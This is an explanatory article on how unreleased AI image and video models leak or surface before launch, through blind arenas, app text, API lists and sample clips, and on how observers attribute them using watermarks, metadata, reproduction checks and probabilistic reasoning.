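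Outsiders learned less about how good Sora was. Some called the results incredible, but people tend to post their best clips, and 217 videos is a small sample compared with the testers' 500,000 requests. At launch, OpenAI said that Sora often got physics wrong and struggled with complex actions over long durations.

### Launch and closure

OpenAI released Sora to paying ChatGPT users on 9 December 2024, except in the UK, Switzerland and the European Economic Area. There is no good evidence that the leak hastened the launch. After showing the first clips, OpenAI had said it would release Sora before the end of the year, according to C21Media. OpenAI says red teamers still had access in December, so the suspension did not stop all outside testing for long, and it may not have affected the red teamers at all.

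Much later, on 24 March 2026, OpenAI announced that it would discontinue both the Sora app and the API. The Decoder's *OpenAI sets two-stage Sora shutdown with app closing April 2026* gives the planned dates as 26 April for the app and 24 September for the API. A company spokesperson cited growing demand for computing power and said the Sora research team would keep working on simulating the world to advance robotics, according to Engadget's *OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app* (2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a simpler range of products, and Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026) describes a wider move away from unprofitable consumer products. None of these explanations involves the artists' protest.

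### Would better treatment have prevented it?

Paying the testers would have addressed one of their complaints and given them more to lose. It might not have satisfied Elwes, who also objected to promoting tools that could replace image makers, and who admits to being in a position to break with a big technology company. The tester who wrote for Domus was in the opposite position and valued the publicity that came with the programme. Established, independent-minded artists give a company credible endorsements, but they can also leave with less risk to themselves.

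Different terms for testers might have helped more. If OpenAI did insist on approving every video, it could have dropped that rule, though more sample clips would then have reached the public. Stricter confidentiality rules look less promising, because some testers shared their access even though they already had to keep details secret. The main penalty was losing early access, which matters least just before a launch, when everyone expects to get the product soon. The group declined to answer when Artnet asked whether it feared other repercussions.

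OpenAI also had some warning, since Elwes had raised objections with the company directly. Listening to critics might have defused this protest, but it is hard to satisfy every one of hundreds of testers. If each of 300 testers independently had a one in 1,000 chance of sharing access, the chance that at least one would do so is about 26 percent. The letter describes the access on offer as "free and unlimited", so limiting how much each credential could do would have made the page less useful to strangers, whatever the testers thought of OpenAI.

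## How do hosted models become visible before launch?

Testers deliberately exposed Sora against OpenAI's wishes, but in the main cases of 2026, outsiders noticed unreleased hosted models while developers were preparing to launch them. Developers have to show a model's pictures to strangers to get their opinions, and they have to add its name to apps and software lists before they can sell it. Enthusiasts watch all of these places, some with automated programs.

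### Blind arenas: the tape models

On Saturday 4 April 2026, three unfamiliar image models appeared in Arena under the names maskingtape-alpha, gaffertape-alpha and packingtape-alpha. Visitors to a blind arena can't choose which models they get, so people who wanted to see a particular one had to keep sending prompts until it appeared. They then posted the pictures on social media.

Arena gets its codenamed models directly from their developers, so this was an anonymous test and not a leak. Dominguez (2026) nevertheless wrote the next day, in *OpenAI’s Next Image Model Just Leaked. The Examples Are Insane*, that someone at OpenAI "forgot to close the curtain". Dominguez also reported that all three models disappeared within hours of people identifying them, and took this as a sign that a release was coming. A release did follow, but the removal was weak evidence for it, because every anonymous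 test in Arena ends with the model's removal.

OpenAI confirmed the link when it launched ChatGPT Images 2.0, which developers can use as gpt-image-2, on 21 April, 17 days after the codenames appeared. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Unveils New Image Generator to Usher in an AI Slop ‘Renaissance’*, OpenAI engineers said on the launch livestream that the model had been in Arena under the three tape names. Guesses about codenames often go unconfirmed, since a company can launch a product without saying how it tested it.

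Gizmodo did not report which of the three versions became the product, or how they differed. Dominguez suggested that OpenAI was comparing settings for safety or quality, which is plausible but unconfirmed.

The early pictures made the model look better than it was, probably because people posted mostly their best results, as with the Sora clips. Dominguez listed shopfronts that passed for photographs, convincing copies of the YouTube and Windows interfaces, and a fake internal document about an Anthropic model that drew 439,000 views. One tester said the model beat Google's Nano Banana Pro "in everything". But the X post that publicised the codenames also included a world map with Nairobi in Saudi Arabia and invented countries called "Ciger" and "Mharee".

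OpenAI had run a similar test a few months earlier. In December 2025, observers found two image models called Chestnut and Hazelnut in Arena and in Design Arena, another comparison site. Windows Report's *OpenAI is Reportedly Working on New AI Image Models* repeated a suggestion that they might launch alongside the text model GPT-5.2, which people expected that day. GPT-5.2 came out without them. OpenAI released its new image model the following week, on 16 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI releases new image model* (2025).

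### Interface text: "Powered by Omni"

Companies often put the code for a new feature into an app before it launches. They hide the feature behind a feature flag, a switch they control from their own servers. On launch day they can turn the feature on for everyone at once, without waiting for people to update the app, and turn it off if something breaks.

The buttons and descriptions for an unreleased model may already be on users' devices, hidden by a flag. Anyone who knows how to unpack an app file can compare the new version with the old one and look for new words. An engineer who sets the flag wrongly can also make the text visible to ordinary users.

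On 2 May 2026, the words "Powered by Omni" appeared in Google's Gemini app. WaveSpeed, a company that sells access to video models, wrote about them the next day. Its later post, *Gemini Omni Demos Just Leaked* (2026), acknowledged that the only evidence at that point had been this one piece of interface text. WaveSpeed had thought Omni might be a new name for Google's Veo video model, a separate video model, or a single model that handled every kind of media. The text did not show which explanation was right, or even that a working model existed.

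### Partial rollout: Omni's first clips

Better evidence came within ten days, when some people found they could use the model. Companies commonly switch a feature on for a small share of accounts, check that it works and widen the group. They also run A/B tests, in which they show different versions to different groups and compare the reactions.

A small share of a popular app's users is still a lot of people. Gemini had 650 million monthly users in October 2025, according to Fortune, so a rollout to one account in 10,000 would have reached 65,000 people. They would not have signed a confidentiality agreement and might not have known they were testing anything. If one in 10,000 of them posted a screenshot, Google could expect six or seven posts.

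OpenAI's tape models had also reached the public in this way. TestingCatalog, a site that looks for unreleased features in AI products, reported on 6 April in *OpenAI tests next-gen Image V2 model on ChatGPT and LM Arena* (2026) that the models had disappeared from Arena over the weekend but were still showing up in ChatGPT. Some users seemed to have permanent access, while others were shown two pictures and asked to choose between them. Removing a model from Arena therefore does not hide it if the developer is also testing it in its own app.

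Over the weekend of 9 and 10 May, Reddit users posted screenshots of a card in Gemini that introduced Omni as "our new video model". The card invited users to remix videos, edit them by chatting and try templates, according to TestingCatalog (2026). By 11 May, clips were circulating. WaveSpeed described one of a professor writing a trigonometric proof on a blackboard and another of two men eating spaghetti in a restaurant. One tester reported that two prompts had used up 86 percent of a paid account's daily allowance. An internal model name, bard_eac_video_generation_omni, also leaked. It contained "omni" rather than "Veo", which made it less likely that Omni was just Veo renamed.

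This was an access leak if Google switched the model on for these users by accident, but not if it was running an A/B test, because then Google had authorised their use. TestingCatalog thought either was possible, but later in the same report called the episode "a controlled leak" that let Google gather reactions before its conference. WaveSpeed also found the timing suspicious. Neither had evidence of what Google intended, and the timing doesn't settle the question, because a real accident would also be most likely in the last weeks before a launch, when engineers are busy connecting a new model to the app.

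Google announced the model on 19 May at its I/O conference. The *Gemini Omni Flash Guide* (2026) from PixVerse, a video platform that added the model to its service, describes what Google released. Most of the predictions were correct.

| Prediction by 11 May | What Google released | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A launch at I/O on 19 or 20 May | An announcement on 19 May | Right |
| A new model that would exist alongside Veo | Omni and Veo as separate lines | Right |
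| Editing by chat as the main attraction | Conversational editing as a central feature | Right |
| A model for video, despite a name that suggests all media | Video with sound, made from text, pictures, audio or other videos | Right about the first release |
| Two versions, Flash and Pro | Omni Flash as the first model | Half right |
| Access through an API | A preview in the Gemini API by July | Right |

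The forecasters disagreed about which version people had been using. TestingCatalog thought the clips probably came from Flash, the cheaper version. WaveSpeed was almost certain that they came from the full version, because each clip used so much of the daily allowance. Google's decision to launch Flash first supports TestingCatalog's view but doesn't prove it. It also shows the risk of identifying a model by how much of the allowance it uses during a trial, since a company may set the limits for other reasons.

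The clips were a poor guide to quality. Reviewers praised the legible equations on the professor's blackboard. When PixVerse tried the finished model, it got readable "bit" and "qubit" labels in one video but a garbled sequence of five ordinary words in another. Google acknowledges that exact text can still be difficult for Omni.

### API model lists: Aurora

Companies that sell access to models through an API usually provide a list of model names, so that customers' software can check which models it can use. A short program can fetch the list every few minutes and report any change. If an engineer registers an unreleased model and makes the entry too widely visible, somebody may notice it almost at once. Customers can't necessarily use a listed model, and its name may not show what kind of model it is.

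Around 18 October 2026, the names aurora-red-alpha, aurora-green-alpha and aurora-blue-alpha appeared in OpenAI's list. According to 智东西's *GPT-Image-3要来了？* (2026) ("Is GPT-Image-3 coming?"), TestingCatalog learned of them from an alert in a developer community called Dev Mode. OpenAI soon removed the entries, and TestingCatalog guessed that the company had published them by accident.

新智元's *OpenAI三大新模型深夜短暂上线* (2026) ("Three new OpenAI models briefly go live late at night") explains why many people expected a coding model. On 9 February, a model called Aurora Alpha appeared without a named maker on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many companies' models. Its description emphasised fast reasoning. Three days later, OpenAI launched GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a very fast model for writing code. Because the timing and emphasis on speed matched, people came to treat "Aurora" as OpenAI's name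 for fast coding models. When the name returned in October, some also wondered whether it referred to GPT-6.1 Astra, a general model that OpenAI had shelved over safety concerns.

Testers then found the same three names in Arena, where the models were generating pictures of cats, which confirmed that they were image models. The theory that they were coding models had depended on OpenAI using a codename consistently, but a company may reuse a word because a team likes it or because nobody remembers the earlier use.

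The Arena tests revealed less about how the versions differed. Lumina, a blogger who tests AI models, found that red was faster and green made better pictures, but published no timings and had not yet been served blue. *OpenAI三款新模型被扒！Fable 5.5都快来了，憋半天就这？* ("Three new OpenAI models unearthed! Fable 5.5 is nearly here, and this is all we get?") (梦瑶, 2026) describes someone who refreshed the site for hours before blue appeared and drew a boy with an umbrella in the rain. Another user asked blue for a bicycle riding a pelican and received a pelican carrying a bicycle through the sky. One tester ranked blue first, green second and red third. These impressions came from a few chance encounters with the models, and nobody had given all three the same prompts under the same conditions.

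Lumina and others guessed that Aurora was GPT-Image-3, but the pictures showed little sign of an improvement large enough to justify that number. In one comparison of tabby cats, red's composition was tidier, but OpenAI's existing GPT-Image-2.5 made more convincing fur. Green made a better picture of a robot hacker than GPT-Image-2.5 did. TestingCatalog found the samples clean and detailed but not stunning.

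On 4 November, OpenAI released Images 2.6, which it says makes pictures 50 percent faster than before. OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026) describes two versions for developers, Flare and Sunburst, and the company's API *Changelog* (2026) lists both under the same date. Neither document links them to Aurora, and no other OpenAI statement is known to do so.

Aurora plausibly became Images 2.6. The release came 17 days after the names appeared, and a modest update would fit the mixed comparisons. Red's speed and green's quality also resemble the difference between Flare, which is faster, and Sunburst, which takes longer over detailed work. That is weak evidence, though, because OpenAI had already used the same two names and much the same division for Images 2.5 in September. There were also three codenames but only two products. Lumina suggested that the colours might be checkpoints or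 settings of a single model, in which case OpenAI could have dropped one. Aurora could also be a later model that OpenAI has yet to release.

The API list entries were an information leak if OpenAI published them by mistake, but nobody outside the company can be sure that it did. The Arena trial, however, was an anonymous test. 新智元 stated that OpenAI left the models there to collect people's preferences for training. That motive is plausible, but the report gave no evidence for it.

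### Sample clips: Seedance 2.5

Outside testers and business partners can also reveal a model by posting images or videos they made with it, with or without the developer's permission.

Clips attributed to Seedance 2.5, ByteDance's next video model, circulated on the Chinese video site Bilibili in 2026. MindStudio's *Seedance 2.5 Delay*, an undated post that was online by early September, describes one of a car chase in the style of films from around 1980. The clip has convincing colours and framing but faulty physics. A car appears from nowhere, another should hit the wreck in front of it but doesn't, and water sprays up without a source.

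The post establishes little beyond the existence of the clips. When MindStudio wrote it, ByteDance had not given a release date or explained any delay. MindStudio called the footage leaked but did not say who had posted it or how anyone knew it came from version 2.5. Good camera work would not prove that it did, because skilled people could already make impressive films with the available version, Seedance 2.0. Neill Blomkamp, who directed *District 9*, had released a short film made with it.

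There is little reason to accept MindStudio's suggestion that the physics errors might be holding up the launch. OpenAI released Sora while admitting that it often got physics wrong, so such errors do not necessarily stop a company from launching. ByteDance could have had commercial or legal reasons to wait, or it could have been on schedule, since it had not announced a launch date. The clips might also have come from an old checkpoint whose faults the developers had since fixed.

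It is unclear whether the Seedance footage was leaked. It would be an information leak if testers shared it without permission, part of an authorised preview if ByteDance let them share it, and a false rumour if somebody relabelled clips from another model. A statement from ByteDance could settle this, as could a named tester who showed the original files and the terms of the invitation.

### Why remembered rumours seem reliable

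Most of the cases in this section ended with a product, which makes rumours about unreleased models look more reliable than they are. People retell the guesses that came true and forget the others. If 30 out of 100 rumours are right, and people remember 90 percent of the right ones but only 10 percent of the wrong ones, they will remember 27 right and 7 wrong, and conclude that rumours are right about four times in five.

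Shortly after Aurora appeared, users found three more unknown models in Design Arena, called Aspen, Cypress and Maple, and nobody could say who had made them. MindStudio repeated talk of a rival to Seedance without giving a name, a maker or a date. Many such stories could be forgotten, because few people will write about them if nothing comes of them.

Some predictions would also come true by chance. OpenAI released image models on 16 December 2025 and on 21 April, 8 September and 4 November 2026. Someone who picked a random day between the first and last of those dates and predicted another OpenAI image model within 30 days would have been right 28 percent of the time. Codenames in Arena are useful evidence only if predictions based on them come true more often than that. They probably do, but showing this would require a list of every codename that appeared, including those that never became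 products.

One launch date predicted from a hosted model was 15 days too early. ETtoday's *OpenAI神秘模型現身Arena 代號「蒙娜麗莎」疑似GPT Image 2.5新版本* (2026) reported that a model called mona-lisa-1 was in Arena in August 2026. Tosea's *GPT Image 2.5 or GPT Image 3?* (2026) estimated a release on 24 August, based on the time between the appearance of earlier codenames and their launches. It separated confirmed facts from speculation and noted that OpenAI had not used the name GPT Image 2.5 or GPT Image 3. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) came out on 8 September.

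Three of the intervals in the table below are 17 days long, which is almost certainly a coincidence. The date of Google's conference determined when one of them ended, and another counts only if Aurora really was Images 2.6. Google's Nano Banana took 14 days to go from anonymous test to launch in August 2025.

| Model and date seen | Route | Claim | Official launch | Days between | Was the claim right? | Status |
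|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chestnut and Hazelnut, December 2025 | Blind arenas | OpenAI's next image model, possibly launching with GPT-5.2 | 16 December 2025 | 15 at most | Right about the model, according to TestingCatalog; wrong about the date | Anonymous test |
| Tape models, 4 April 2026 | Blind arena | OpenAI's next image model | 21 April 2026 | 17 | Yes; OpenAI engineers confirmed it | Anonymous test |
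| "Powered by Omni", 2 May 2026 | Interface text | A new Google model or product called Omni | 19 May 2026 | 17 | Yes | Undetermined |
| Omni clips, 11 May 2026 | Partial rollout | A video model that is good at editing, in Flash and Pro versions | 19 May 2026 | 8 | Mostly; Google launched Flash first | Undetermined |
| Aurora names, about 18 October 2026 | API list | A coding model from OpenAI | None linked to Aurora | Unknown | No; the models made images | Undetermined |
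| Aurora models, about 18 October 2026 | Blind arena | GPT-Image-3 | None linked to Aurora; Images 2.6 came out on 4 November | 17, if Aurora was Images 2.6 | Unresolved | Anonymous test |
| Seedance 2.5 clips, by early September 2026 | Sample clips | Footage from ByteDance's next video model | No date announced when MindStudio wrote | Unknown | Unverified | Undetermined |

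## How do observers work out whose model it is?

A developer can settle who made an anonymous model by claiming it, as OpenAI's engineers did with the tape models. Until then, people rely on clues that vary widely in quality. The table ranks six of them, strongest first.

| Clue | What it can identify | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Provenance signal | The company whose system processed an image | Another company's product may be using that system |
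| Reproduction of a known image from the same settings | The weights in a file | One wrong setting spoils the match, and related models draw similar pictures |
| API metadata | The company whose servers list or run the model | Companies reuse names, and people can forge screenshots |
| Codename pattern | A possible series of tests by one developer | Anyone can pick a similar name |
| The model's own statement | What its training data or instructions contain | It may give another company's name |
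| Visual style, judged by eye | A resemblance | Developers train on similar pictures and copy one another |

Reproduction can be as convincing as a provenance signal, but it usually requires a copy of the weights, so it is little help with a hosted model.

### mona-lisa-1 and luna-lisa-alpha

On 9 August 2026, an X user reported that a new model called mona-lisa-1 had appeared in Arena and was far better than OpenAI's current image model. The same day, AiBattle, an X account that follows blind arenas, reported that OpenAI's verification tool had detected an OpenAI watermark in the new model's pictures. On 20 August, testers found luna-lisa-alpha, which one of them described as a newer checkpoint of the same model.

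Both were anonymous tests, but the evidence that OpenAI was running them is weaker than the number of articles suggests. Tosea traced the watermark report to AiBattle's post but could not retrieve the attached images to check them. DoNews' *OpenAI新图像模型‘mona-lisa-1’现身盲测平台* ("OpenAI's new image model 'mona-lisa-1' appears on a blind-testing platform") mentions several testers who found the watermark signal, but it names none of them. The article is also labelled as automatically written by an AI model, so its claim may rest entirely on AiBattle's post. Tosea found no published provenance evidence for luna-lisa-alpha.

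Some of the claims that circulated appear to have been made up. Blog posts gave mona-lisa-1 scores of 1,393 for generating images and 1,467 for editing them. Tosea downloaded Arena's public leaderboard, did not find mona-lisa-1 among its 76 models, and could not trace the scores to any source.

OpenAI released ChatGPT Images 2.5 on 8 September, 30 days after observers first saw mona-lisa-1 and 19 days after they first saw luna-lisa-alpha. Neither name appears in OpenAI's announcement.

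### Signed metadata and invisible watermarks

OpenAI marks its images in two ways. The older method, used since 2024, is to attach a record called Content Credentials, which shows which tool made or processed the file and when. The record follows a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group.

Anyone could type such a record, so the company signs it. Signing software calculates a short code from the picture and the record, then combines the code with the company's secret key. Anyone can check the resulting signature with a matching public key. If somebody edits the record or moves it to another picture, the codes no longer match and the check fails. Faking a valid OpenAI signature would require OpenAI's secret key.

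Removing the record is much easier. A screenshot doesn't copy the metadata, and resizing a picture, converting it to another format or uploading it to a website can also remove it.

The second method, SynthID, is an invisible watermark developed by Google DeepMind. OpenAI's *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026) announced on 19 May that the company would add it to images from ChatGPT, its coding tool Codex and its API. The signal is in the pixels themselves, where a detector designed for it can find it. A screenshot copies the pixels and so may keep the watermark, but heavy cropping, compression or added noise can damage it beyond recognition.

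The two methods complement each other because a watermark is harder to lose and a signed record can hold more information. OpenAI announced a public verification tool on the same day, so observers could not use it when the tape models appeared in April.

### What a positive result means

A user uploads a file, and OpenAI's tool reports whether it found C2PA metadata, a SynthID watermark or neither. Since July, developers have also been able to run the check from their own software. According to OpenAI's *Content provenance*, this version of the check reports on the two signals separately. For the metadata, it can show which company signed the record, whether the signature is valid, when the image was made and which model made it.

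In OpenAI's example, that last field contains only "gpt-image", the name of the whole family. The example result for SynthID leaves the model blank. A positive result for mona-lisa-1 would therefore point to OpenAI without showing whether the model was the future Images 2.5, another experiment or the existing Images 2.0.

OpenAI has also become more cautious about what a positive result proves. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Gets Serious About Detecting Fake Images* (2026) reports that when the tool came out, the company told users that a picture with either signal "was generated by OpenAI tools" and that errors were rare. OpenAI's current guidance says only that one of its tools "likely processed" the content, which could be a real photograph that someone uploaded to ChatGPT for a small change.

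This leaves room for mistakes and hoaxes. A prankster could make a picture in ChatGPT and say it came from mona-lisa-1, and the check would come back positive. To rule this out, a tester needs to show that the picture came from the codenamed model, for example with a screen recording of the Arena battle. The original file would also help, because its signed record may show when the image was made, which should match the time of the battle. Nobody had published such a record for mona-lisa-1 when Tosea looked on 22 August.

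Even a perfectly documented result would show only which system made the image, and other companies build products on that system. OpenAI's launch announcement for Images 2.5 quotes one of them, Higgsfield AI, on how well the new model edits pictures. Images from the API carry both signals, so if such a company entered its own unreleased product in an arena, the verification tool could find OpenAI's watermark in every picture. The signals contain nothing about the user or organisation that requested the image, so they could not distinguish that product from a model entered by OpenAI. EvoLink, a company that sells access to AI models, concluded that OpenAI was "one community hypothesis, not the identified provider".

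That is a little too cautious if AiBattle's report was accurate. A model that OpenAI was preparing to release explains an OpenAI watermark more naturally than a customer's product does, particularly when testers thought it beat the model customers could then buy. But the report's accuracy is uncertain, because it came from one account and Tosea could not repeat the check.

### What a missing signal means

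A negative result proves much less. The file may have lost its metadata as it was shared, or the watermark may have become too faint to detect. OpenAI also lists unsupported models and file types as possible reasons, and an experimental model might well be unsupported. Coverage varies when customers use OpenAI's models through Microsoft's Azure cloud service. The tool checks only for OpenAI's signals, so it would not recognise another company's model.

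A tester could easily check whether Arena's own handling of pictures is why the tool finds no watermark. Arena shows voters the models' names after they vote, so the tester could collect pictures from OpenAI's public models there and run them through the tool. If it finds no watermark in those, its failure to find one in a codenamed model's pictures is not evidence of who made the model. Pictures from other companies' models would test for false positives. With both comparisons, even a modest number of pictures would be better evidence than one screenshot of a positive result.

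### The "Hello Asuka" check

People who have a model's weights can try to check whether it is the same model that a company runs on its servers. In October 2022, people who had downloaded NovelAI's leaked model tried to do this by making the same picture on their own computers and on the paid service. Their reference picture showed Asuka Langley, a character from the anime series *Neon Genesis Evangelion*, sitting cross-legged on a chair.

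The check relies on reusing the seed, which fixes the starting noise. NovelAI's *Seed*, a help page, explains that the service shows the seed for every image and lets users enter it again. A program called a sampler then removes the noise in steps. The reference picture used 28 steps of the Euler sampler, which calculates each step as

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + (\sigma_{\text{next}} - \sigma)\,\frac{x - D_W(x,\sigma)}{\sigma}$$

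Here x is the unfinished picture, σ (sigma) is the amount of noise it still contains, and D_W is the clean picture that a model with weights W predicts from the prompt. If σ falls from 10 to 9, the picture moves a tenth of the way towards the prediction. The sampler adds no new noise, so the same prompt, seed, settings and weights should always produce the same picture. Someone who has matched the prompt, seed and settings can therefore use the picture to test whether the weights match too.

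An unrelated model might also draw Asuka on a chair, but it would almost certainly not put every strand of hair in the same place as NovelAI's model does. A close match is strong evidence that the leaked file came from NovelAI, and it does not depend on what the company or the thief said.

A mismatch is harder to interpret than a match because it can have causes other than the weights. *NovelAI Tutorial* (aiamiauthor, 2022) records several. NovelAI's website added "masterpiece, best quality" to the start of each prompt without showing it. The user had also typed "masterpiece", so the prompt for the home version had to include the word twice, and leaving out the second one changed the picture. The Euler a sampler adds new noise at each step, and its pictures did not match until the hobbyists' software offered a setting for the seed of that noise.

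NovelAI had also changed how its model processed prompts. Stable Diffusion uses a separate text model to turn the prompt into numbers, which it takes from that model's final layer. NovelAI took them from the second-to-last layer. Someone running the right weights with the wrong layer would therefore get different numbers from the same prompt and produce a different image.

Different graphics cards also gave slightly different results, so testers had to accept small variations. aiamiauthor listed the full NovelAI model as working with the standard Euler sampler. A second model, trained for tamer pictures, matched only partially, and aiamiauthor was still asking what was missing.

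People later used the picture in accusations like the one against Anything v3. In another Hugging Face thread, *aaa*, the user gittohaburyuusyutu cited a "Hello Asuka test" and named several popular community models. The opening comment is now hidden, and the accusation remains unverified.

The check is much weaker for a merged model than for an exact copy, because merging changes the weights and so changes the picture, and the tester has to judge whether it is similar enough. Models descended from Stable Diffusion may generate similar pictures from the same noise even if none contains NovelAI's work. A fair test would include several models made before the leak. If they also generated something like the reference picture, the resemblance would be weak evidence that the merged model contains NovelAI's work.

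None of this would have helped with mona-lisa-1, because Arena's visitors write only a prompt and cannot set the seed.

### API metadata

API metadata is everything a model's software interface reveals apart from the images or video, such as model names, server addresses and error messages. It is good evidence when it comes directly from the developer, because outsiders cannot add a model to, for example, OpenAI's own list of models. That list linked the Aurora models to OpenAI even while people guessed wrongly about what the models did. A listing on a service that resells other companies' models is weaker evidence, because somebody other than the developer may have written the name and description.

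Metadata can disappear quickly, and a screenshot of a list is easy to fake. The best proof is a copy of the response saved with the time and address, preferably by more than one person. Code that contacts the developer's servers can also be convincing, as it was on the artists' Sora page.

On 22 August, Tosea looked for metadata about OpenAI's next image model. It read the list of image models in two of the company's published software libraries, searched OpenAI's public code for "gpt-image-2.5" and "gpt-image-3", and checked the log of API changes. It found neither name. Arena's server rejected its request for information about the codenames.

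Seventeen days later, OpenAI released gpt-image-2.5-flare and gpt-image-2.5-sunburst. No public code had used the name at the time of the search, but a company can keep a name out of its public code until launch day, so an empty search is poor evidence that a model does not exist.

### Codename patterns

Developers often test several versions of a model at once under related names, so similar names help observers group models but are much less useful for identifying the developer. The names mona-lisa-1 and luna-lisa-alpha share the word "lisa", which suggests a common origin. The names of OpenAI's earlier tape models also ended in "alpha", but software developers everywhere use that word for an early version.

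One observer noticed that OpenAI had a family of text models called Sol, Terra and Luna, with Luna as the cheap one, and suggested that luna-lisa-alpha might be a small, cheap image model. But people who look long enough will find a meaning that fits a name, and "Luna" could equally have been a joke about the moon or a random choice. Images 2.5 came out in two versions named after the sun's activity, Flare and Sunburst, and nobody outside OpenAI knows whether either was luna-lisa-alpha.

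Testers also connected these models with one called lina-alpha, according to 凤凰网's *最强生图模型要来了？* ("Is the strongest image model coming?", 2026). The similar name was no more proof than the others. A rival could pick such a name to cause confusion, and observers can get the maker wrong even without deception, as they did with the anonymous video model HappyHorse.

### What the model says about itself

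Users can ask an image model to draw a sign naming the company that made the model. The sign is weak evidence because a model can draw words whether or not they are true. The tape model that drew a fake document about an Anthropic model could just as easily have drawn an Anthropic employee badge.

When asked who made it, a model may name another company whose name appeared in its training data, especially if that company's products are famous. The name may also come from a separate text model that rewrites the prompts and may have a different maker. A developer who wants to stay anonymous can instruct the text model to give no answer or a false one.

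A less direct method is to ask for things that happened on known dates and see where the model's knowledge stops. One tester concluded that mona-lisa-1 knew nothing after August 2025, which would make its knowledge older than that reported for GPT Image 2. Tosea took this as evidence that the model was an adjusted checkpoint or a distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) rather than a completely new flagship. Either is possible, but a new model could also have old knowledge, because a developer can improve how a model draws without adding recent pictures to its training data. Old knowledge also does not identify the company.

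### Visual style

Most people start with how the pictures look. Testers thought luna-lisa-alpha kept a character's face and clothes more consistent than earlier models did and produced less of the grain they associated with OpenAI's images. They also noticed odd repeating patterns in clouds and plants. One tester gave the same prompt to luna-lisa-alpha, GPT Image 2, Google's Nano Banana Pro and Grok Imagine, which is a much better test than comparing unrelated pictures.

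Shared faults are usually better clues than shared strengths. Every developer wants consistent characters and readable text, so a model that has them could come from anyone. Few developers would deliberately copy the grain in another model's pictures, though their own model might pick it up by training on them.

Observers have to decide in advance what would count against their theory. Some grain in mona-lisa-1's pictures could suggest an OpenAI model, because earlier OpenAI models had it, while less grain in luna-lisa-alpha's pictures could suggest that OpenAI had fixed the problem. If an observer would accept either result as a sign of OpenAI, the grain cannot help identify the maker.

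The testers disagreed about how much had changed. The person who first posted about mona-lisa-1 found it far better than GPT Image 2, while another experienced tester thought the new models did not even deserve the name 2.1. Tosea reports that visitors got a hidden model in about one battle in ten, so collecting 20 of its pictures would have taken around 200 battles. Most people judged from far fewer pictures. Statistical methods that compare many pictures can do better than judging by eye.

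### How much should a clue change your mind?

Bayes' rule gives a way to combine a clue with what somebody believed before. It works with odds, which are the chance that a claim is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{clue if OpenAI made it})}{P(\text{clue if someone else did})}$$

The fraction on the right measures the strength of the clue. A clue that is equally likely either way has a strength of 1 and changes nothing, however striking it looks.

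All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an observer starts out 40 percent sure that OpenAI made a codenamed model, which means odds of 0.4 to 0.6, or about 0.67. The observer then notices a style of lighting that is three times as likely if OpenAI made the model. This raises the odds to 2, a probability of 67 percent. If the observer instead checks for a watermark, the tool finds it in 90 percent of OpenAI's pictures and wrongly reports it in 1 percent of others. A positive result is therefore 90 times as likely if OpenAI made the model, and it raises the odds to 60, a probability of 98 percent.

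The table starts from 40 percent each time and shows how much the answer depends on the details.

| Invented evidence | Chance if OpenAI made the model | Chance if someone else did | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar style of lighting | 60% | 20% | 67% |
| The observer finds a watermark | 90% | 1% | 98% |
| The same, but 5% of other makers' entries use OpenAI's API | 90% | 5.5% | 92% |
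| A stranger reports a watermark, and strangers report one in 10% of the cases where there is none to find | 91% | 10.9% | 85% |
| The observer finds no watermark | 10% | 99% | 6% |
| The same, but the website's compression has cut detection to 20% | 80% | 99% | 35% |

The third and fourth rows match the situation with mona-lisa-1 better than the second does. A very reliable detector is less useful when people learn of its results from strangers, because a false report can be much more likely than a false alarm. The last two rows show that the same negative result can nearly rule out OpenAI or hardly matter, depending on whether Arena's handling of pictures damages the watermark.

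Observers can multiply the strengths of several weak clues only if the clues are independent, which means that, once we suppose who made the model, seeing one clue does not make the others more likely. If the lighting, the lettering and the skin texture each seem three times as likely with an OpenAI model, and the three are independent, their combined strength would be 27, and the probability would rise from 40 to 95 percent.

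Suppose instead that another company trained its model on thousands of OpenAI's pictures. Its model could pick up the lighting, lettering and skin texture together. In the extreme case, the three always appear together, so an observer who has seen the lighting learns nothing from the other two, and the probability should stay at 67 percent. Real clues usually fall between these extremes, so the second clue should count only for what it adds to the first.

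The same problem affects stronger evidence. OpenAI's system adds both the metadata and the watermark, so another company's product that uses the system could produce pictures with both. Finding the second signal makes a technical error less likely, but neither that nor checking 50 more pictures helps to rule out this explanation.

News reports can also share a cause. Ten articles that repeat AiBattle's post count as one report of a watermark, and people who have read it may then see OpenAI's style in pictures they would otherwise have been unsure about. That single report is most of the evidence that OpenAI made mona-lisa-1, so the attribution is probable but unconfirmed. The evidence for luna-lisa-alpha is weaker because it depends largely on a similar name and on testers who already thought they knew who had made mona-lisa-1.

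## Can a model be identified from its images alone?

Software can often identify which public model made a picture, even without a watermark or metadata, by comparing the picture with samples from every candidate model. Outsiders cannot generate samples from an unreleased model, so the software may attribute that model's pictures to the wrong one with high confidence. It can still provide some evidence, especially after launch, when anyone can compare the new product's output with pictures saved from an anonymous test.

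### Why a model's pictures form clusters

A prompt leaves most of a picture's details open. A request for a painting of a rainy street full of umbrellas does not specify the colours, the viewpoint or the size of the crowd. Naseh, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *Text-to-Image Models Leave Identifiable Signatures*, found that one model tends to fill in these details in much the same way each time, even with a different seed, while other models fill them in differently. For the same prompt, pictures from one model therefore vary less than pictures from different models.

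To measure this, the researchers used CLIP, a neural network that has learned to match pictures with captions. Its image encoder turns a picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for similar pictures. Each embedding is a point in a space with hundreds of dimensions, where one model's pictures for a given prompt usually cluster together.

### Finding the nearest cluster

Suppose a blind arena shows a picture and its prompt. An investigator sends the same prompt to every candidate model and makes k reference pictures with each. The encoder, written φ (phi), turns picture j from model i into an embedding, and the investigator averages each model's embeddings to find the centre of its cluster, called the centroid:

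$$e_{i,j} = \phi(I_{i,j}), \qquad c_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_{i,j}$$

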